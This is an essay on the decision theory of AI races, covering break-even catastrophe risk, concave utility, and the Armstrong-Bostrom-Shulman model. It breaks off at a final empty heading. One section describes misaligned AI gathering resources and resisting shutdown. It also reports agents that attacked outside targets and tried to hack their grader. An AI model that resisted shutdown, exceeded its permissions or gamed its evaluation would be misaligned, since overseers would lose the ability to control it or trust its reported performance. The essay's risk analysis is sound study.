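# How a shared risk of AI catastrophe changes the expected value of racing

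## Background: AI races, shared disasters and concave utility

An AI race is a contest between companies or states to build very powerful AI first. A competitor can raise its chance of winning by cutting safety precautions. The competitors disagree about who should win, but it would be bad for all of them if the winner's AI escaped human control and harmed everyone, including the people who built it. Researchers study such contests with decision theory, which deals with choices under uncertainty, and game theory, which deals with choices whose results depend on what others choose.

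### Why being first seems to matter

The usual goal in an AI race is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as good as the most competent humans at every cognitive task. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) lay out the case for racing before arguing against it. AGI could do most or all human labor. Large groups of AGI systems could then speed up economic and technological progress, and a country far ahead in both would soon be far ahead militarily. At the extreme, the leader gains what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead big enough to make complete world domination possible. A competitor that expects this has reason to hurry, both because it wants the advantage and because it fears what a rival would do with it. In the United States, the common fear is that China would use AGI to entrench authoritarian rule.

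Economic arguments support the same conclusion. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* describes a path on which growth keeps accelerating and the leader ends up producing more than 99 percent of global output. The research organization RAND has modeled competing blocs and found conditions under which falling behind becomes essentially permanent. But Forethought's outcome depends on the leader making a concerted effort to stop others from copying its technology, and under other conditions in RAND's model, the blocs converge. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that rivals can steal models or sabotage data centers, so a narrow lead may not bring dominance.

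Still, competitors act on what they expect, and many expect a great deal from winning. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) quote President Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and a congressional commission's 2024 call for a program modeled on the Manhattan Project, though they doubt that China is racing in the same way. Companies also have commercial reasons to race. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, warned that commercial incentives can spur a race to the bottom.

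### How precautions cost time

Rendall and colleagues point out that AGI is faster and easier to build without regard for safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that keeping control of a model depends on careful training, the ability to look inside the model and see what it is doing, and the developer's willingness to hold it back when something looks wrong. These safeguards take time, which a less careful rival can use to move ahead.

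In November 2026, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, disclosed that the company had delayed pretraining, the first large stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks to secure the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and improve its alignment (how well it acts as its designers intend). *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" when leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is about half of a three-month lead. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Eli Lifland, 2026), written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, holds that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the US lead over China. If so, no competitor could slow down enough to make the risk very small without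 losing its lead.

Racing also does harm indirectly, by reducing the time for safety research. If it doubles the speed of development, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suppose, each generation of AI lasts half as long before a stronger one replaces it, so researchers have half as long to study it and use it for safety work. Supporters of racing reply that safety researchers need advanced systems to study and to use as assistants, so going slowly delays their research too. Some also argue that a lead can buy time for safety work later. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose 2024 essays urged the United States to compete fiercely, argued that a country well ahead can use part of its lead to work on alignment at the critical moment. That is possible, but only if the leader actually stops to do so, and Rendall and colleagues see little sign that Washington would.

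### Why a loss of control would not spare the leader

The International AI Safety Report 2026 describes loss of control as one or more AI systems operating outside anyone's control, according to a summary by the security association ASIS International. Regaining control may be expensive or impossible.

Rendall and colleagues explain how an AI catastrophe could come about. Developers train AI systems partly by rewarding them, but the reward is only a stand-in for what the developers want. Many different goals can produce the same rewarded behavior, so a system can behave well in training and very differently in use. More power, more resources and continued operation would help it achieve almost any goal. A sufficiently capable system with the wrong goals would therefore tend to gather resources and resist shutdown. It could do terrible harm without being hostile to anyone, by using up resources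 that people need.

The catastrophe is shared because no step in that chain depends on whose AI it is. If a system's goals have diverged from its developer's, the developer has no special protection, and people in the leader's country need the same resources as people on the trailing side.

In the summer of 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked outside targets, including the AI platform Hugging Face, without being asked to. The agents also tried to hack the grader that scored their performance. The economic damage was minimal, but Amodei argues that a more capable but no better aligned swarm could have done catastrophic damage.

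Losing a race to a rival is different from a disaster that everyone shares. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* separates takeover by misaligned AI from takeover by whoever controls the AI, in which case somebody has won. Katja Grace, who surveys AI researchers about risk, argued in a 2023 Time article that one party in a classic arms race could always, in theory, get ahead and win, whereas in an AI race "the winner may be advanced AI itself." Grace compares the situation to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore, where everyone falls in if the ice breaks. They could all get across by stepping carefully, but one person reasons that another, Bob, might sprint, and that it would be safer to sprint first, with more care than Bob would take.

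### The four outcomes

Each competitor has four outcomes to compare. Each outcome has a utility, a number that measures how much the competitor values it.

| Outcome | Utility | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Safe win | u_W | The competitor builds powerful AI first and keeps control of it |
| Guaranteed share | u_S | Nobody races, and the competitor receives an agreed part of AI's benefits |
| Safe loss | u_L | A rival builds powerful AI first and keeps control of it |
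| Disaster | u_D | Misaligned AI harms every competitor, whoever built it |

The competitor wins the race with probability p, and the race ends in shared catastrophe with probability q.

Most people would rank the outcomes in the order of the table. They disagree mainly about how far apart the last two are. Rendall and colleagues cite a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and fear that officials who think this way could accept a double-digit risk of losing control. Taken literally, the slogan implies that u_L is below u_D. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, by contrast, note that human extinction may be substantially worse than an adversary's dominance.

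### Expected utility and concave utility

The standard way to value a gamble is by its expected utility, which is the sum of each outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. Utilities affect choices only through the relative sizes of the gaps between them, so moving the zero of the scale or changing its units makes no difference.

A fair coin toss will leave a person with total wealth of either $100,000 or $400,000, an average of $250,000. If each doubling of wealth adds one unit of utility for this person, and $100,000 has a utility of 0, then $200,000 has a utility of 1 and $400,000 a utility of 2. The toss has an expected utility of ½ × 0 + ½ × 2 = 1, the same as the utility of $200,000. So $200,000 is the toss's certainty equivalent, the sure amount the person values as much as the gamble. The $50,000 gap between the certainty equivalent and the average measures how much this person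 dislikes the risk.

The dislike arises because each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before. Going from $100,000 to $200,000 adds 1 unit, but the next $100,000 adds only about 0.6. Utility with this shape is called concave, and the doubling rule is one example, known as logarithmic utility. Someone with linear utility, for whom every extra dollar is worth the same, would value the toss at its full $250,000.

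### The argument from abundance

A well-known argument against racing relies on concave utility. In his 2018 talk *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, Eric Drexler argued that in a future with a thousand times today's resources, taking everything would be worth little more than having a reasonable share. His 2024 essay of the same title develops the point with logarithmic utility.

Suppose two parties begin with equal holdings, and total resources grow by half. An equal split leaves each party with 1.5 times its original holdings. If one party takes 90 percent of the total, it has 2.7 times its original holdings and the other has 0.3 times, so both have a lot to gain or lose from how the total is split. If the total instead grows a thousandfold, an equal split gives each party 1,000 times its original holdings, or about 10 doublings. Taking 90 percent gives a party 1,800 times, or 10.8 doublings,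 and even the party left with 10 percent has 200 times its original holdings.

Suppose a competitor can either accept a sure half of the total or gamble for the whole, where the winner takes all the growth and the loser keeps only its old holdings. With linear utility, it should gamble if its chance of winning is above 50 percent. With logarithmic utility, that chance must be above about 91 percent, and higher still if losing would leave it poorer than before. Under logarithmic utility, the certainty equivalent of an even gamble is only about 2 percent of the total, so a competitor with these preferences should take almost any deal it can trust.

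*Coercive Cooperation* (Drexler, 2025) gives a starker version for great powers. Each side gets 95 if both cooperate, while a side that dominates gets 100 and its victim gets −100. With those payoffs, a side would need a 97.5 percent chance of winning for the gamble to be worth taking. Drexler's *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* (2025) argues that no state can justify such confidence, because none can know what its rivals have already developed or stolen.

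Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* also advocates this kind of deal. It describes a future in which the United States and China agree to share at least some of the coming resources while neither knows who might dominate. This uncertainty makes the bargain possible, because a side already sure of winning would have much less reason to sign.

The strength of the argument depends on what the competitors want. Drexler notes that most people would care far more about doubling their present income than about doubling an enormous windfall, though logarithmic utility treats the two as equal. If that is right, the extra gain from taking everything is worth even less than the figures above imply. But this applies only to consumption, and states also compete for power over rivals, which doesn't become less scarce when there is a thousand times as much of everything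 else. Drexler concedes that the value people place on power over others remains a problem, and that a small material difference may understate "the joys of crushing an adversary."

The usual form of the argument also has a gap, because it compares only winning with losing. Drexler counts the danger that an attempt to take everything will start a destructive war, but the payoffs in *Coercive Cooperation* have no separate entry for an AI that escapes its builder. Shared catastrophe adds that third outcome, and it matters most for the competitor with the best odds. If winning and losing were the only possibilities, a side certain to win would have no reason to settle for half. Once victory itself can end in disaster, even that side is gambling, and above some level of risk it too should prefer the share. That level depends heavily on u_D, the value of disaster. A formula for wealth can't supply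 u_D, because logarithmic utility falls without limit as holdings approach zero, so anyone using it has to set u_D separately.

### From the value of racing to the choice to race

Competitors may all take a gamble that is bad for every one of them. This can happen in a Nash equilibrium, which is a set of choices, one for each competitor, where no competitor can gain by changing only its own choice. Such an equilibrium can be worse for everyone than some other set of choices, because reaching the better set can require several competitors to change at once.

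Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum illustrate this with two competitors, using numbers meant only to show the order of preference. If both hold back, each gets 3. If both race, each gets 2. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Racing pays better whatever the rival does, so both race, though both would prefer the 3. The authors then lower the payoff when both race from 2 to 1, to account for the severe risks of a race. Racing together is now a worse result for each side, yet a competitor that stops alone still falls from 1 to 0. Both racing remains an equilibrium. (They go on to question the other numbers too, and conclude that racing is generally in no one's interest.)

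The shared loss therefore raises two questions. How much does it lower the value of racing compared with a guaranteed share? And when does it change a competitor's decision to race, if that competitor cannot be sure its rival will stop?

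## The arithmetic of a race that both sides can lose

A shared loss makes racing less attractive, but how much less depends on what a competitor would get by not racing. It might receive a guaranteed share under a deal, or a rival might win. The formulas below are original calculations that apply the definition of expected utility to the four outcomes. Several published race models contain special cases of them.

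### What racing is worth

With probability q, the race ends in shared catastrophe, which is worth u_D. With probability 1 − q, the winner keeps control of its AI, and the competitor is that winner with probability p. The expected utility of racing is therefore

(1 − q) × [p × u_W + (1 − p) × u_L] + q × u_D

For example, suppose a competitor values a safe win at 1, a disaster at 0 and a safe loss at 0.6. The 0.6 means that a safe loss is as good to this competitor as a gamble with a 60 percent chance of a safe win and a 40 percent chance of disaster. If the competitor has even odds of winning, a race without any risk of catastrophe is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8. A 20 percent risk of catastrophe leaves an 80 percent chance of getting that value, so the race is worth 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64.

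The formula assumes that the risk is the same whoever wins. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) drops that assumption. It models two states that can each race toward superintelligence or pause. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. Both states lose C in a disaster. The winner's precautions determine the chance of disaster for both states. If both take the same precautions, their expected utility reduces to the formula above.

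In practice, cutting precautions tends to raise both p and q. The formula treats both as inputs, so it can calculate the value of a particular race but not how careful each competitor will choose to be.

### What sharing adds

We can see the effect of sharing the risk by comparing it with a race where disaster strikes only the leader. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had pairs of people play such a race. In each round, a participant chose Safe development, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a one-in-five chance of being the last. Unsafe choices raised a participant's own risk of a setback, up to 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group. The setback could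 strike only someone who won or tied. In *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), which uses the same kind of race to study large language models, a leader who suffers the setback loses everything they have earned, including the prize.

In a race like this, a competitor is exposed to disaster only when it wins, so racing is worth

p × [(1 − q) × u_W + q × u_D] + (1 − p) × u_L

Subtracting the value of racing under a shared catastrophe leaves

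(1 − p) × q × (u_L − u_D)

Sharing the risk lowers the competitor's expected value further, by the chance that the rival wins, times the chance that the rival's AI then escapes control, times the difference in value between a safe loss and a disaster. In the example above, this comes to 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.06. The 20 percent risk lowers the competitor's expected value by 0.16 in all. The other 0.10 comes from the danger of its own AI, which it would face even if a disaster harmed only the side that caused it.

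Sharing the risk of catastrophe makes no difference to a competitor that considers losing the race just as bad. *Let's compete with China on AI social impact* (Elgan, 2026) quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who told an audience in September 2026 that if China were to pull ahead on AI, "then nothing else matters." For someone who means this literally, u_L and u_D are about equal, so a catastrophe after China has won would make things hardly any worse. Sharing the risk matters most to a country that expects to live well after losing to a rival with safe AI, because it has a lot to lose if that rival is careless.

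The effect of sharing the risk also depends on each side's chance of winning. A side certain to win bears the whole risk anyway, so sharing adds nothing for it either. The effect is largest for a trailing side with almost no chance of winning, which would be nearly safe if a disaster harmed only the winner but faces the entire risk q if it harms both sides.

This limits what the experiment can tell us about AI races. Participants who fell behind tended to choose Unsafe more often, and Fernández Domingos and Han found no significant difference in behavior between maximum risks of 60 and 90 percent. But a trailing participant who sprinted would face the setback only if the sprint worked, and a losing participant was unaffected by the winner's shortcuts. People might behave differently if the winner's setback could also wipe out the losers' earnings. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of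 Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a race with this kind of shared risk, in which a catastrophe that begins at any AI lab destroys every lab's stake.

### The most risk worth taking against a deal

Now suppose the competitor could have a guaranteed share instead. The competitor with the most reason to refuse is one that is certain to win. For it, racing is worth (1 − q) × u_W + q × u_D, while the deal is worth u_S. The two are equal when

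q = (u_W − u_S) / (u_W − u_D)

This fraction gives the break-even risk of catastrophe when the alternative to racing is a deal. The numerator is how much better winning is than the deal, and the denominator is how much better winning is than disaster. If a side's share of the deal is worth 0.75 on a scale where disaster is 0 and winning is 1, even a side certain to win should refuse to race once the risk of catastrophe exceeds 25 percent.

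A competitor that might lose should tolerate less catastrophe risk. With even odds of winning and a safe loss worth 0.6, a race without that risk is worth 0.8, slightly more than the 0.75 share. This competitor should take the deal once the risk exceeds about 6 percent.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, reaches the same break-even formula for an agreement in which nobody builds, which it gives a utility of 0. If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, the break-even risk is 1 / (1 + 9), or 10 percent. If doom is 99 times as bad, it is 1 percent. The result doesn't depend on the odds in a two-sided race or on how bad it would be to lose, because a competitor that breaks a pause while its rival keeps it has nobody to race against and is certain to come first.

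A deal to share AI's benefits is better than nothing happening, so it lowers the break-even risk. If the share is worth half as much as winning, the 10 percent in the essay's example falls to 5 percent. Abundance also lowers the break-even risk. *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* uses thousandfold growth and logarithmic utility, which make an equal split worth about 10 doublings and taking everything about 11. Even if a disaster only returned the winner to its present holdings, the break-even risk would be about 9 percent, and it would be under 5 percent if the disaster were as far below present holdings as taking everything is above them.

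These low limits depend on disaster being much worse than the deal. One reader argued in the essay's comments that winning could be as good as doom is bad, or better, since the winner might direct the resources of a large part of the universe. If winning is exactly as good as doom is bad, the break-even risk is 50 percent. The same reader pointed out that for an individual leader, building superintelligence quickly could be the difference between dying of old age and living more or less forever. Such a leader might think a long pause would only delay their death. If a pause were worth only 0.1 on a scale from 0 for disaster to 1 for winning, the break-even risk would be 90 percent. The essay's author replied that most government decision-makers aren't thinking about life extension, though the heads of AI companies might be.

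### The most extra risk worth taking against a rival

Without a deal, a competitor that holds back may simply let its rival win. The rival's victory carries its own risk of catastrophe, q. Suppose the competitor could win instead by cutting precautions, which would raise the risk to q + d. Letting the rival win is worth (1 − q) × u_L + q × u_D, and winning is worth (1 − q − d) × u_W + (q + d) × u_D. Setting the two equal and solving for d gives

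d = (1 − q) × (u_W − u_L) / (u_W − u_D)

This is the break-even added risk, d, against a racing rival. It doesn't depend on the value of a guaranteed share, because no such share is on offer. If a safe loss is worth 0.6 and the risk of catastrophe is 20 percent if the rival wins, d is 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32. The competitor would therefore accept a total risk of up to 52 percent to win, even though it doesn't consider losing especially bad.

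The factor 1 − q appears because who wins matters only if the winner's AI stays under control. A competitor therefore has less reason to add risk when its rival is more dangerous, but the total risk it will accept still rises because the rival's own risk is higher. If the rival's risk is 50 percent, the same competitor will add only 20 percentage points, but the total it will accept is 70 percent.

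The same expression appears in an early model of AI races, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which also sets a win at 1 and a disaster at 0. In that model, the gain from winning rather than letting another team win is s × e, where s is the chance of avoiding disaster and e, or enmity, measures how bad a rival's safe victory is. Since s is 1 − q and e is 1 − u_L, this gain equals the break-even added risk. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates the expected payoffs as s for the winner and (1 − e) × s for each loser. Both are multiplied by s because the winner and losers share the risk of disaster.

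If losing is as bad as disaster, the break-even added risk is 1 − q. Adding this to the rival's risk of q gives a total of 100 percent, so the competitor would accept any risk to win.

### Why risk aversion usually lowers both limits

Crawford (1991), in *Arrow-Pratt Characterization of Comparative Risk Aversion*, sets out the standard way to compare how concave two utility functions are. One person is at least as risk-averse as another if a concave function, one that rises by less and less, converts the second person's utilities into the first's. Crawford shows that this condition holds exactly when the first person's certainty equivalent is no higher than the second's for every gamble. The proof uses Jensen's inequality, which says that the average of a concave function is never more than the function's value at the average.

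This result applies directly to the choice between racing and a deal. Racing is a gamble and the guaranteed share is a sure thing, so a competitor that becomes more risk-averse values the race less but the share no differently. When the alternative to racing is letting a rival race, both options are gambles, and the theorem doesn't determine which loses more value. A short argument answers that question for both limits, as long as disaster is the worst outcome.

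Setting the utility of disaster at 0 and of a win at 1 changes no choices. The break-even risk against a deal is then 1 − u_S, and the break-even added risk is (1 − q) × (1 − u_L). Let f be any concave transformation of the utilities, rescaled so that f(0) = 0 and f(1) = 1. Between any two points on its graph, a concave function never falls below the straight line joining them. Here the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) has height x at each x, so f(x) is at least x between 0 and 1. Both u_S and u_L lie in this range, so the transformation can't lower them, and both break-even risks fall or stay the same.

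A safe loss worth 0.6 is as good as a gamble with a 60 percent chance of winning and a 40 percent chance of disaster. Someone who dislikes gambles more will prefer the safe loss, so it must be worth more than 0.6 to them. They then have less reason to risk disaster to avoid losing. They also have more to lose if the winner's AI escapes, so greater concavity makes sharing count for more as a fraction of the gap between winning and disaster.

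The argument fails if losing ranks below disaster, as it would for someone who takes "Better dead than Red" literally. Then u_L is negative. To the left of 0, the graph of f lies on or below the straight line instead of above it, so a concave transformation pushes u_L further down and raises the break-even added risk. That risk was already above 1 − q, which means this competitor would choose certain disaster over letting the rival win.

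Risk aversion can then make a competitor more reckless. Suppose a careful strategy gives a 60 percent chance of a safe win and a 40 percent chance of a safe loss, while sprinting gives a 40 percent chance of a safe win and a 60 percent chance of disaster. Let a win be worth 1 and disaster 0. If losing is worth −0.25, the careful strategy is worth 0.5 and the sprint 0.4, so the competitor is careful. A more risk-averse competitor might value losing at −1. Its careful strategy is worth only 0.2, while the sprint is still worth 0.4, so it sprints because that rules out a safe loss, the outcome it fears most.

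Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that teams could hate each other this much, but don't model it. Roussel and colleagues' model rules it out, because W can't exceed 1 and so a safe loss is never worth less than 0. Even for a competitor with such preferences, greater risk aversion lowers the break-even risk against a deal if the guaranteed share is better than disaster.

### A worked example

Let x be what a competitor ends up with, as a fraction of what a winner would have, and let its utility be x^ρ. Utility is linear when ρ is 1, is the square root of x when ρ is 0.5, and becomes more concave as ρ gets smaller. A winner has a utility of 1. A disaster leaves nothing, so its utility is 0. This treats being dead as no worse than being destitute, an assumption that some models avoid by assigning death its own utility.

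Half of what a winner would have is worth 0.5^ρ, so the break-even risk against a half share is 1 − 0.5^ρ. The table also shows the break-even added risk against a rival whose victory carries a 20 percent risk of catastrophe. That break-even point depends on whether a loser keeps a quarter of what a winner would have or nothing.

| ρ | Break-even risk against a half share | Added risk if a loser keeps a quarter | Added risk if a loser keeps nothing |
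|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (linear) | 50% | 60 points | 80 points |
| 0.5 (square root) | 29% | 40 points | 80 points |
| 0.1 | 6.7% | 10 points | 80 points |

The last column doesn't change because concavity raises the value of outcomes between disaster and winning, and losing with nothing is as bad as disaster. If disaster were instead as far below having nothing as winning is above it, every figure in the second column would be half as large.

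Certainty equivalents express the same preferences as amounts of resources. Suppose the odds are even and the loser gets nothing. Under linear utility, a race without catastrophe risk is worth a sure 0.5, the same as a half share. A 20 percent risk lowers this to 0.4, so the competitor should prefer the half share. Under square-root utility, the race is worth a sure 0.25 even without catastrophe risk, and the 20 percent risk lowers this to 0.16. That drop of 0.09 is slightly smaller than the 0.10 drop under linear utility, but it is 36 percent of the race's original value rather than 20 percent.

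None of that drop comes from the risk being shared, because a loser who already has nothing can't lose anything in the disaster. If the loser instead keeps a quarter of what a winner would have, the loser's utility is 0.25 under linear utility and 0.5 under square-root utility.

| Expected utility of racing at even odds | Linear | Square root |
|---|---|---|
| No risk of catastrophe | 0.625 | 0.75 |
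| 20% risk that strikes only the leader | 0.525 | 0.65 |
| 20% risk that strikes both | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| What sharing takes away | 0.025 | 0.05 |

Sharing the risk lowers expected utility twice as much under square-root utility as under linear utility, because a risk-averse competitor puts a higher value on the quarter of the resources it could still have kept. The certainty equivalent, measured in resources, falls from 0.525 to 0.5 under linear utility and from about 0.42 to 0.36 under square-root utility. In both cases, most of the loss comes from the competitor's own chance of winning and then losing control, which lowers expected utility by 0.1 with or without sharing.

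A very risk-averse agent cares almost entirely about its chance of getting a modest amount, so the size of the prize hardly matters to it. *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), which proposes training AI systems to be risk-averse about resources, describes an agent that prefers a 51 percent chance of $394 to a 50 percent chance of taking over the universe. A competitor with ρ = 0.1 is less risk-averse than that, but it still gets 93 percent of a winner's utility from half of a winner's resources.

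### A deal or a racing rival

The competitor with ρ = 0.1 would turn down a certain win with a 7 percent risk of catastrophe if it could have half of what it would win instead. If its only alternative were to lose everything to a rival, it would accept any risk of catastrophe. Its preferences are the same in both cases. Any claim about how much risk makes racing a mistake therefore needs to specify what happens if the competitor doesn't race.

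The LessWrong essay *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* replies to Hunter Ash, who argued that deterrence can't work unless the probability of doom is "well north of 50%." He worried that the other side might build AI in secret, align it and win before anyone could respond. The essay's 10 percent figure applies when the rival is keeping to a pause. If the rival will build regardless, the essay's payoffs partly support Ash, because building too is then better than standing aside at any risk short of certain doom. The disagreement is partly about how bad doom is, but also about whether a competitor could trust its rival to stop.

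AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* describes a small game in which each player does best by making the same choice as the other. A player who builds AI loses 1 and brings a 50 percent chance of a disaster in which everyone loses 10. If there is no disaster, a player who built alone takes 10 from the other. When neither builds, both get 0, but a player who builds alone expects −1, so it is better to hold back if the other will. When both build, each expects −6, but a player who holds back against a builder expects −10, so it is better to build if the other will. Even a 50 percent chance of disaster doesn't deter a player facing a builder, because losing the race is as bad as the disaster.

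In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a state must also think disaster much worse to pause alone than to keep a mutual pause. They assume that racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe if the racing state wins, while pausing is safe. Suppose the states are equally capable, the winner takes everything, and there is little uncertainty about the technology (σ = 0.1). If both pause or both race, each has a 50 percent chance of winning. A state that races alone has an 82 percent chance, leaving its rival 18 percent. With a safe loss at 0 and a safe win at 1, their formulas imply that a state should keep a mutual pause if disaster is at least 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. To pause while its rival races, it would have to think disaster at least 8.9 times as bad. If a safe loss were worth 0.3 instead of 0 (W = 0.7), the two figures would fall to about 0.8 and 5.9. A state whose estimate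 lies between the two figures would pause only if its rival did too.

Competitors' behavior doesn't show which case they are in, or whether they have calculated the expected value of racing. *AI as a Trojan horse race* compares them to cities hurrying to drag wooden horses through their own gates before their enemies can. The cities don't know whether the horses contain treasure or soldiers, and other cities' haste is no evidence either way.

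Anthropic has applied both comparisons to itself. Lawfare quotes its view that a unilateral pause "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider deliberation that is missing. Anthropic also warned that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it let the least cautious developers catch up. But in a statement quoted by the Daily Caller News Foundation, the company said it expects it would slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. That would require a way for developers to check that others around the world had stopped and that nobody was secretly using the pause to get ahead.

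## The first model: how competitors come to skimp on safety

So far the risk of catastrophe has been a given number, but in a real race it depends partly on how careful the competitors choose to be. Armstrong and colleagues built the first formal model of that choice, released as a technical report in 2013 and published in *AI & Society* in 2016. Many later race models extend it.

### The rules of the race

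Each of n teams has a capability c, which stands for its talent, money and other resources. Each team's capability is equally likely to be any value from 0 to μ, independent of the other teams' capabilities. Each team then chooses a level of precautions s, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds AI first.

The winner's AI is safe with probability s and causes a disaster for everyone with probability 1 − s. Only the winner's s matters. To each team, its own safe win is worth 1, a rival's safe win is worth 1 − e, and a disaster is worth 0. Here e is enmity, which runs from 0 for a team that doesn't mind who wins to 1 for a team that thinks losing is as bad as a disaster.

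For example, suppose one team has a capability of 0.9 and chooses precautions of 0.8, while another has a capability of 0.6 and chooses 0.4. The weaker team wins, by 0.2 to 0.1, and the chance of disaster is 60 percent. The stronger team's extra precautions protected nobody, because they made that team lose the race.

The number μ measures how much capability matters compared with skimping on safety. Taking complete precautions always lowers a team's score by one point. If μ is 10, capabilities usually differ by much more than that, so a team gains little by being careless. If μ is 0.1, even the weakest team can beat the strongest by being slightly less careful.

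Teams take some precautions even in a fierce race because they want to win something worth having. *Superintelligence 28*, a reading-group guide to the chapter on this kind of race in Bostrom's book, points out that a team spending nothing on safety is competing for a world that will be worth nothing. Such a team would often do better to accept a lower chance of winning a more valuable world.

Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium of this race. They suggest that teams might reach it gradually, each cutting its precautions a little in response to cuts by the others. The result depends on what the teams know about one another.

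### When nobody knows any team's capability

Suppose first that teams don't even know their own capabilities. This is plausible because a laboratory that knows its budget and staff may still have no idea how hard advanced AI is to build or which approach will work.

With the same information, all teams choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team cuts its precautions by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by about ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e, so the cut gains it s × e × ε/μ. The cut also makes disaster more likely by ε if the team wins, and it would have won anyway with probability 1/n, so the cost is ε/n. Setting the gain equal to the cost gives

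s = μ / (e × n)

or complete precautions if this comes to more than 1. With two teams, μ = 1 and e = 1, each team chooses s = 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. The cuts cancel out. Each team still has an even chance of winning, exactly as it would if both had taken complete precautions, but half the value of the race is gone.

### When each team knows only its own capability

A team that knows it is strong can be careful and still be likely to win. Suppose two teams each take precautions in proportion to their capability, so that s = k × c for some number k. The stronger team then always wins, and a team with capability c wins with probability c/μ.

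A team's score is now (1 − k) × c. Cutting precautions by ε lets it overtake rivals whose capability is up to ε/(1 − k) above its own, which raises its chance of winning by ε/((1 − k) × μ). Each of those extra wins is worth k × c × e. The cost is ε times the c/μ chance that it would have won anyway. The two are equal when k × e = 1 − k, so k = 1/(1 + e). With n teams, the same reasoning gives

s = c / K, where K = 1 + (n − 1) × e

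and a team with a capability of K or more takes complete precautions.

To find the chance of disaster, we average 1 − s over the possible winners. The winner is the strongest of n teams, and the probability density of its capability is n × cⁿ⁻¹ / μⁿ. If μ is no more than K, integrating from 0 to μ gives

1 − (n × μ) / ((n + 1) × K)

If μ is larger than K, only winners with capability below K risk disaster, and integrating from 0 to K gives the chance of disaster as Kⁿ / ((n + 1) × μⁿ). With two teams, μ = 1 and e = 1, K is 2 and the winner's capability averages 2/3. Dividing by K gives average precautions of 1/3, so the chance of disaster is 67 percent.

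### When everyone knows everything

If all capabilities are public, only the gap Δ between the two strongest teams matters. To overtake the leader, the second team must take precautions lower than the leader's by more than Δ. It then wins a race worth about s − Δ instead of losing one worth s × (1 − e). Overtaking stops being worthwhile when s × e = Δ, which is when the extra risk it needs to take equals the break-even added risk. The leader therefore chooses

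s = Δ / e

or complete precautions if its lead is at least e.

Suppose the lead is 0.2 and enmity is 0.5. If the leader took complete precautions, the second team could win with precautions just under 0.8, and it would prefer that to a safe loss worth 0.5. So the leader cuts its precautions to 0.4. The second team would now have to cut its own to 0.2 to win, and a 20 percent chance of a safe win is worth no more to it than a 40 percent chance of a safe loss. It gives up, but the leader's reduced precautions leave a 60 percent chance of disaster.

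To overtake, the second team must give up the same 0.2 of safety however careful the leader is. In this model, the leader protects its lead by cutting its own safety, which makes winning worth less to both teams because a race that will probably end in disaster is hardly worth winning.

Averaging over all possible gaps gives a chance of disaster of 1 − μ / (e × (n + 1)) when μ is no more than e. When μ is larger, we add (μ − e)ⁿ⁺¹ / (e × (n + 1) × μⁿ), because a leader more than e ahead is completely safe. The formulas give these results for two teams:

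| What the teams know | μ = 1, e = 1 | μ = 1, e = 0.5 | μ = 2, e = 1 | μ = 2, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No capabilities | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Their own capability | 67% | 56% | 33% | 19% |
| Every capability | 67% | 42% | 42% | 23% |

Nobody has measured μ or e for a real AI race, so the percentages aren't forecasts, and the comparisons between them are more useful. Lower enmity reduces the risk wherever there is any, and so does making capability more important. Surprisingly, the race becomes more dangerous when teams know more about their capabilities. In the second column, teams that know nothing take complete precautions, while teams that learn their capabilities run a risk of 42 or 56 percent.

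A team that knows only its own capability takes risks when it is weak, so the winner is dangerous only if every team is weak. When all capabilities are public, the leader takes risks whenever the second team is close behind, even if both are strong. When μ is large, a close race is much more common than a field of weak teams. With two teams, μ = 10 and e = 0.5, the chance of disaster is under 1 percent with private knowledge and about 5 percent with public knowledge.

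More competitors usually raise the risk of catastrophe. At μ = 1 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 0 to 60 percent with no information, from 56 to 72 percent with private information, and from 42 to 67 percent with public information. The exception is when μ is large and information is private, because extra teams then make it less likely that the strongest team is weak. At μ = 4 with private information, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7 to 4.0 percent.

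### Where concave utility enters

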